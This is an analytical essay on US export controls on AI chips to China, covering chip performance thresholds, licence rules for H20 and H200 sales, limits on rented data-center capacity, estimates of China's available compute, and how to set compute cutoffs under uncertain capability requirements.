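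Chipmakers could easily avoid a limit on each chip's TPP by dividing a powerful design into several small chips and joining them. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern manufacturing processes. Cutting a chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three equal pieces reduces the TPP of each to 1,600 but leaves the density unchanged.

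BIS sets out two categories of controlled chips in its 2025 framework:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside both categories, whatever its performance density. Matching one H100 would take about ten chips just under that limit, not counting performance lost in connecting them.

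### The 2022 and 2023 limits and the chips built to fit them

The first AI chip limit, in October 2022, used a different pair of measures. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip's speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. BIS gave broad reasons for the rule, including weapons design and mass surveillance, but the thresholds closely follow the specifications of the A100, then the best-known AI chip, much as the supercomputer definition proposed in 1988 followed those of the Cray-1.

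Nvidia soon sold two chips in China that technically complied with the rule. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Both chips could still do arithmetic in the number formats used for AI training as fast as the originals. In the conversion formula, a slower link matters only if it lowers utilization. DeepSeek-V3's training ran at about 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak, within the usual range for large runs, though this somewhat overstates utilization because the training used 8-bit numbers. The cut in link speed probably gained the United States little time.

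In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the changes as closing loopholes and gives November 17 as their effective date. BIS also extended the controls to more countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

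Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits closely under the new limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just below 3.2. These are the approximate specifications of the main chips:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
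| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 is a weak chip for training. A developer would need about 217,000 of them to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, almost seven times the number of H100s it would need.

For inference, the H20 can be faster than an H100. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A model of 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that about 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can produce more tokens per second. When a data center serves many users together, one reading of the parameters serves them all, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the H100 is faster.

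Fast memory also helps with part of post-training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many answers. TPP and performance density don't measure memory, so the 2023 limits left out much of what made the H20 useful. In December 2024, BIS began to control the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, calling it critical to large-scale training and inference. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but in July it agreed to grant licences.

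### H200 sales since January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China much faster chips, the H200 and the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. Under the rule that followed, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

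The memory limit fills the gap that the H20 exposed, but both limits are again based on the specifications of existing chips. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. A rule also has to limit the number of chips to hold China below a compute requirement.

The rule does limit quantity, capping shipments to China at half of US shipments, measured in aggregate TPP (Mayer Brown, 2026). If Nvidia shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to ship 100,000 to China, enough to perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The cap rises with American demand, so a year later it could allow several times more, even if the compute needed for a dangerous ability had fallen.

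Applicants must also certify that the exports won't delay American customers' orders or divert manufacturing capacity from similar or better chips meant for those customers. The Federal Register text requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely. Every shipment must be tested in the United States before export. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the chips would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country for those tests. The tariff took effect on January 15, 2026, the same day as the rule.

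Morrison Foerster's list of the changes BIS made in November 2026 does not include these terms, so they appear to remain in force. Companies can apply for licences under these terms, but BIS may not grant the licences and Chinese companies may not buy.

### Chip quotas in the Diffusion Framework

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but which was never enforced, relied much more on quantities and covered most of the world. BIS argued that earlier rules had addressed the danger of even small numbers of chips reaching hostile military and intelligence services, while the framework addressed clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

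The framework left the strict rules for China and other arms-embargoed countries unchanged. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, such as Japan and Britain, could generally import chips to those places without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. Buyers in the remaining countries faced three main limits, shown here with the 90-day training runs they would allow at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization:

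| Allowance | TPP | H100s | Possible run in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Each country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Each approved company in each country, by the end of 2027 | 5.1 billion | 320,000 | 10^27 |

The small-order allowance, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes, required a notice to BIS but no licence, and orders under it did not count against the country's quota. Thirty separate buyers could therefore have imported more chips in a year than the country's three-year quota allowed, though combining those chips in one cluster would have defeated the purpose of the exception and perhaps violated its terms.

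The approved companies had to meet security requirements to hold a "national validated end user" authorization. BIS offered a universal version of this authorization to companies headquartered in the United States or the allied countries. Those companies could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing capacity in any one country outside the allied group, and no more than 25 percent outside the group in total.

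BIS said it set the small-order allowance "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models" and sized the country allocations to let buyers develop any model short of the frontier. The conversions are consistent with both aims. The largest 90-day training run on chips from small orders would use about a twentieth of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which the framework controlled the weights of closed models. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could slightly exceed 10^26 FLOP, a level xAI passed with Grok-3 a month after the framework appeared.

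The allocations also made sense only with some forecast of how fast frontier training compute would grow. BIS expected leading developers to build clusters "many times larger than those that exist today" by the end of the decade, but gave no growth figure in its background explanation. If the largest runs grew 4.4-fold a year from Grok-3's 10^26 FLOP, they would reach about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is more than 40 times the training compute a full country allocation could provide in 90 days, and about seven times what an approved company could.

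The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the allocations for only three years. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* cites the changing AI industry, national security needs and geopolitics as reasons for leaving later years open. That was sensible because projections lose their value quickly, but a quota pegged to the frontier serves a different purpose from one pegged to a dangerous capability. A country can fall 40-fold behind the largest training runs in compute and still reach a fixed capability milestone as methods improve.

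### The November 2026 limit on rented capacity

The framework had also tried to limit rented computing. A company in an allied country that imported chips under the framework's main exception had to certify that it would not rent outsiders enough capacity to train a model whose weights were controlled, which meant a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. A data center operator would have had to work out how much computation each customer could accumulate. The November 2026 rule instead uses TPP, which an operator can add up from its list of chips.

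Until that rule, export controls largely did not cover renting chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that they did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia, for example, that no one could ship to it in China. The new rule still controls the chips themselves, and its limit of 12 million TPP applies to the capacity a data center provides to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

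BIS published the rule but says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, they would perform:

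(12 × 10^6 × 10^12 / 16) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days

TPP measures speed, so the total keeps growing for as long as the customer rents the chips:

| Length of run | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 180 days | 4.7 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 365 days | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

At 16-bit precision, a Chinese developer with one data center at the limit could repeat DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pre-training in a little over three months and V3's in about four. V4-Pro, which matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks, would take about a year. That would fall to ten months if methods improved tenfold a year and the developer waited for some of that improvement before starting. Training V4-Pro in 90 days would take about 50 million TPP, four times the limit. The rule therefore slows training at V4-Pro's level but would not prevent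 it, even in a single data center.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not clearly connected the number to any such model. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the restricted capacity as a level that could be used to train or run advanced models that might support weapons development or cyber espionage. (The document calls them "super intelligence" models because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".) The rule's official summary does not explain why the limit is 12 million TPP. That limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Framework would have let one buyer import each year as a small order.

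This threshold is also far below what the January policy allows. The hypothetical 100,000 H200s shipped to China would together provide about 130 times the rented capacity that triggers a licence in one foreign data center. Both limits only determine how BIS treats an application, and the November rule also provides for case-by-case review. But if the same developer can use either shipped chips or rented capacity, it would be hard to justify both limits with a single compute requirement.

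### Linked data centers

The 12 million TPP limit applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could put just under 760 H100s in each of several neighbouring buildings and stay below the limit in every one.

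The definition should cover an operator that runs its buildings as one system. It is less clear how it would apply to a customer that rents from several unrelated operators and connects the sites itself. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take 43 data centers, each at the limit. With a method like DiLoCo, these could train a model together while exchanging updates only occasionally, so an operator might struggle to tell the traffic from ordinary file transfers. No one has shown publicly that such a method works at that scale with so many sites, and each additional site would add delays and costs.

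Many other uses don't require linked sites. A developer can test new methods in one data center, generate synthetic data in another and serve users from a third. At 10 percent utilization, chips totaling 12 million TPP could process about 66 billion tokens a day with a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its cyber ranges, so those chips could support about 660 attempts a day. Once a model can attack company networks, for example, the limit does little to restrict its use.

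Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects the size of the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity to be important subjects for public comment.

### Exemptions and deadlines

The licence requirement for data centers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat. But the chips that run them can also train language models, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer uses them for. Large Chinese technology companies often do both.

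Ordinary export controls often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. The new rule has no such minimum, so it covers a foreign server that contains any controlled American chips. A data center that begins serving Chinese companies above the limit after receiving its chips also needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export.

A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report their shipments, which Stan says they must do monthly. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. The rule gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a customer's chip is not a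 controlled AI chip, which is meant to keep Chinese designers from having advanced chips made abroad.

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Shipments already on their way have a conditional 30-day grace period. A data center that was already above the limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or it may face restrictions on future exports. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

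## How much compute a restricted country can obtain anyway

An export limit delays a milestone only if it keeps the restricted country's compute below what the milestone requires. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s, and China has access to chips equivalent to roughly 2.8 million H100s. Limiting further sales therefore could not keep the country as a whole from reaching a milestone that requires 10^26 FLOP. A limit might still delay a milestone that requires 10^28 FLOP, or slow a developer that can get only a small share of China's chips.

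Analysts estimate the available compute by adding up legally purchased chips, smuggled chips, chips made in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, then subtracting the chips used to serve users. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, although it can be faster for inference.

Aqib Zakaria did the addition in April 2026, in the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an investigation by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy:

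| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures mostly describe the end of 2025. They count chips sold, including any that have since burned out. Zakaria is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

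### Legal purchases and smuggling

Legal purchases are the best-documented source of compute for a restricted country, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of the total.

*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a forum post, estimates that China could legally import 700,000 to 900,000 H200s under the January 2026 rule, which would more than double its legal stock. But Nvidia had not shipped any of them by spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. US regulators required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

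Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. Epoch AI reduces the alleged total because some allegations may be wrong, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells.

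The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts at 25 percent but thinks could be from 10 to 80 percent. Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

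### Rented chips

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain source. Zakaria added up known clusters, many of them in Southeast Asia, and allowed for others he had not found. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. At the upper end, China would have rented about five times as much compute as it had at home.

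Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because long-distance communication adds delay. This objection is weak because the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the foreign data center during training. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

The November 2026 rule on rented capacity has already changed some plans. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week the US announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Earlier that month, it had reportedly been looking for chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Companies can also rent smuggled chips at home. Bloomberg obtained documents describing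 a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips in China, though Moonshot disputes them, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

### Chips made in China

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expected Nvidia to produce 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

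One limit on Huawei is yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. If defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially with the area of each piece of silicon:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

If a factory averages 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of dies (the pieces of silicon in a chip) measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45 percent of those measuring 400. Huawei reduced its die size by almost exactly this much between its 2025 and 2026 chips, probably because it now depends more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment. SMIC also fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan.

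The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year. Half will use a slower kind of memory, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

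If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its yearly output would reach about a million H100-equivalents by 2028, little more than its total for 2026. Output could grow much faster after that. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

The announced size of a data center can overstate the supply of chips. By July 2026 Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had finished a 1-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026). For comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts. At that ratio, a full gigawatt would support the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, more than half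 of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Z.ai is unlikely to have obtained that many chips. It reportedly runs several clusters of 10,000 chips, and each cluster is equivalent to between 3,400 and 7,700 H100s if the chips perform like Huawei's 910B or 910C.

Chinese chips can handle sizable training runs. Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported training its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the run took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and about 33 days. That is as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, although LongCat performs well below the leading models. Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could repeat Kimi K3's pre-training (2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by his estimate) in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending mostly on how often the chips fail or sit idle.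 Developing such a model, including experiments and post-training, takes at least five times as much compute as the final pre-training run.

### What remains for training

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese companies' chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. He assumed 55 percent utilization, partly because demand varies over the day, so serving users occupies the equivalent of about 431,000 H100s. He put the chips used for training at 128,000.

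Together these account for only a fifth of Zakaria's total. Corvino assumed that the rest were in transit, awaiting installation, held in reserve or idle between training runs, which brought his own estimate to 2.8 million as well. This agreement is weak support for the total, because it depends on his assumption that 20 percent of chips are in use at any time. His estimate would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

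About 2.4 million chips remain after subtracting those that serve users, enough for 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. The 128,000 already used for training could perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The limit on one training run is probably closer to the lower figure or below it, because many companies share the chips and different makes are hard to combine.

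Serving users may also take a growing share of compute. Corvino notes that AI use worldwide has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate Chinese services would occupy more than 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it lacked chips (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

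By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, so China had access to roughly 14 percent, including rented chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. That is only moderately more than China's total, and it was split among three companies. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

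World AI compute capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a newer figure of 2.5-fold, based on chips sold each quarter since 2024. China's supply is probably growing more slowly. China had 1.8 million legal, smuggled and domestic chips at the start of 2026. Huawei's output, plus as much smuggling as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, would raise that to about 3.2 million by the end of the year, a 1.75-fold increase. Adding 900,000 H200s would make the increase 2.2-fold.

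### Turning supply into time

Let R be the compute requirement today and S the largest training run the country can manage today, both in FLOP. If supply grows s-fold a year and the requirement falls g-fold, the two meet after:

t = ln(R/S) / ln(s × g) years

Suppose a capability requires 100 times the compute a restricted country has. If the country's supply doubles each year and the requirement falls to a third of its previous level, the gap shrinks sixfold a year and closes in ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years. Cutting the initial supply tenfold widens the gap to 1,000 times and lengthens the wait to 3.9 years, a delay of about 1.3 years.

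As long as the country starts below the requirement, a tenfold cut adds the same time whatever the size of the gap. It adds less if the country starts above the requirement. With five times the compute it needs, a tenfold cut leaves the country short by a factor of two, a delay of less than five months. The growth rates matter too:

| Supply growth, s | Fall in requirement, g | Time to close a gap of 100 | Time added by a tenfold cut |
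|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 2 | 10 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

The last row may be the most realistic, since 10 is the better-supported estimate of g.

A tenfold cut is also far more than the November rule could achieve nationally. If the rule ended all foreign rental, China's total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million, a delay of only about three months when s is 2 and g is 3. If China had been renting 9 million, the delay could be a year. A developer that trains mostly on rented chips could lose a much larger share of its compute than the country as a whole.

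Uncertainty about China's total number of chips matters less than uncertainty about how many of them one developer can use. At the same growth rates, the range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million chips, equals about half a year of growth, while the range for one developer, 128,000 to 2.4 million, equals 1.6 years.

### Whether the controls have worked

Chinese developers' release schedules are the most direct evidence that controls slow them. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release takes about the same compute, that implies Moonshot gets at least half of its compute abroad. Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with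 about 3 trillion parameters, and one source expects the new rule to push the release into 2027. The delay also suggests that Z.ai's gigawatt data center is far from full.

These reports describe expectations and schedules, and developers who want the rules relaxed have a reason to stress the harm. A second cause of the delay to GLM-5.5 is that American companies have become better at stopping others from distilling their models. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation had partly made up for the shortage of chips. The restrictions on chips and distillation therefore reinforce each other, and their effects are hard to separate.

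According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in 2026 that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this reasonable for inference, but estimates that large training runs need eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip. Selling China better chips would therefore make a large difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

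Critics reply that controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and one quoted by Tom's Hardware says US policy has "already largely backfired". Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, while Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. LongCat is the critics' best technical evidence because it shows that a Chinese company can now complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP without American chips. Scarcity may also have pushed developers towards efficient designs. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, and it came close to the leading American systems with comparatively little compute, as Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. Cunningham concludes that controls raise costs and shape Chinese models, but increasingly don't determine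 whether companies can build them.

Both sides can be right about different years. For now, extra demand does little to increase Huawei's output because the company can't get enough memory. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment hold back Chinese production even as controls on finished chips encourage it. It is also unclear how much of that encouragement comes from US controls. SemiAnalysis argues in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the Chinese government was already determined to secure its own supply, and it restricted imports of the H20 after the US agreed to allow them.

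In the example with a gap of 100, the delay formula implies that a tenfold cut would cause no added delay only if it spurred domestic production enough for supply to grow at least 4.9-fold a year. The cut would add 1.3 years if supply still doubled annually, and about seven months if supply tripled. Epoch AI projects no growth near 4.9-fold a year through 2028, although its optimistic scenario for 2030 implies that Huawei's output would grow about fourfold a year after 2028.

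Faster growth also helps more the longer it lasts. If one country starts with a tenth of another's supply but triples it every year while the other doubles its own, the first overtakes the second after 5.7 years. Under those assumptions, the control would delay every milestone the country could otherwise have reached within 5.7 years and bring forward later ones.

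## Choosing a cutoff when the requirement is uncertain

A forecaster may estimate that a milestone requires 10^27 FLOP when the true figure is a tenth or a hundredth of that, but an official still has to write one number into the rule. The standard approach is to replace the single estimate with a probability distribution, which gives the chance that a given amount of compute is enough. The cutoff then depends on how much risk the government will accept and on the drawbacks of a stricter limit.

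### Combining the errors

Errors in an estimate of required compute multiply, so they are easiest to add up in orders of magnitude. An estimate that is too high by a factor of 10 for one reason and 100 for another is too high by three orders of magnitude. The standard deviation measures the size of a typical error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds are smaller than one standard deviation.

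Theory and extrapolation from test scores each give an estimate of the compute requirement, and an official can average them or choose one. If the theoretical estimate has a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude and the extrapolation has one of 1.2, weighting them by inverse variance gives theory 8 percent of the weight. Even that is too much, because the Direct Approach, the source of the theoretical estimate, produces an upper bound. Averaging the exponents of its 10^35 FLOP and an extrapolated 10^27 FLOP with these weights would raise the estimate more than fourfold without any evidence that the requirement is higher. Theory is more useful for ruling out extremely high values.

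Better methods, post-training and inference all lower the requirement, and each allowance for them adds an error of its own. Plausible sizes, in orders of magnitude, are:

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from test scores | 1.2 | In the invented network-attack test, three tasks in a hundred changed the estimate 13-fold |
| One year of better methods since the tested models | 0.4 | Epoch AI's range for g of 2 to 50, treated as a 90% range around 10 |
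| Post-training and inference | 0.5 | A 10- to 100-fold reduction in training compute on most tasks |

Independent errors partly cancel, because one may be too high when another is too low. Bad luck in a test, for example, has nothing to do with how fast methods improve. If all three errors were independent, the total would be:

√(1.2² + 0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.4

Errors with a common cause don't cancel in this way. The broader estimates of g include some gains from post-training, so a forecaster who underestimates reinforcement learning will probably get both allowances wrong in the same direction. If those two errors always moved together, their standard deviations would add:

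√(1.2² + (0.4 + 0.5)²) = 1.5

A common cause can also make errors offset each other, as errors in k, the effect of compute on ability, partly do.

An error in the estimated rate of progress accumulates each year. An error of 0.4 a year grows to 1.6 after four years, which is more than the error from extrapolation. An error in the rate also affects every milestone at once. A government that accepts a 5 percent risk on each of three milestones has a 14 percent chance of at least one failure if the risks are independent. If the risks all depend on the same forecast of progress, the chance is closer to 5 percent, but a failure would probably involve all three milestones.

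### An illustrative distribution

Take a hypothetical milestone with a median requirement of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. These numbers are only for illustration and don't describe any of the three example milestones. The chance that a training run of C FLOP is enough is:

Φ((log₁₀(C) − 27)/1.5)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. For 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives Φ(−0.67), or about 25 percent. A limit set at a tenth of the best estimate therefore still leaves a one-in-four chance that a developer could reach the milestone without exceeding it. To reduce the chance to 5 percent, the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the median:

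27 − 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 24.5, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 300 times below the best estimate.

If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, the median after two years is about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the chance that 10^26 FLOP is enough has risen to 49 percent. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, that chance is 75 percent after two years.

The spread of the distribution can matter as much as the median. With the same median, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 orders of magnitude would lower the 5 percent cutoff from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 5 × 10^23, a factor of about 45. Better measurement could therefore justify a looser limit even if it left the median unchanged.

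Evidence from existing models can also raise the cutoff. Suppose developers have trained many models with up to 10^25 FLOP and none has reached the milestone. If these failures ruled out every requirement below 10^25, removing that part of the distribution would raise the 5 percent cutoff about sevenfold, to 2 × 10^25. In practice, failures are rarely conclusive enough to rule out that whole range.

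### Weighing harm against cost

The forecast does not establish that 5 percent is the right risk to accept. A government could instead compare the harm it wants to avoid with the cost of a tighter limit. Let H be the harm if the milestone is reachable below the cutoff, and let b be the cost of lowering the cutoff by a factor of ten, including lost sales, enforcement, and the value of useful models that nobody trains. Both must be measured in the same unit, such as dollars.

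Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as the reduction in expected harm exceeds the cost. The best cutoff, c, is the point where the two are equal:

H × f(c) = b

Here c is in orders of magnitude and f is the density of the distribution, the probability per order of magnitude near c. If H is 10 times b, the density at the best cutoff is 0.1. In the illustrative distribution, that occurs 1.4 standard deviations below the median:

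27 − 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ 24.9, or about 8 × 10^24 FLOP

If H is 100 times b, the best cutoff is about 10^23.2, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The chance that the milestone is reachable below the cutoff is 8 percent in the first case and 0.5 percent in the second.

The equation also has a solution above the median, but the total cost peaks there, so a small move in either direction would reduce it. If H is less than about 3.8 times b, the equation has no solution and no limit is worth its cost.

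Two officials who agree on the forecast can therefore want cutoffs more than 50 times apart if they disagree about how bad the harm would be or how much the lost benefits matter. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to a 10^26 threshold by asking whether a model of that size might be needed to cure cancer. His objection was a claim about b, and a better scaling law would not settle a disagreement about b.

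H is also hard to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm and proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks. It lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological weapons attack. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad range, and recommends margins of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds. The 166 experts questioned for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that several groups of stakeholders should set thresholds. That is sensible if the choice depends on values as well as technical forecasts.

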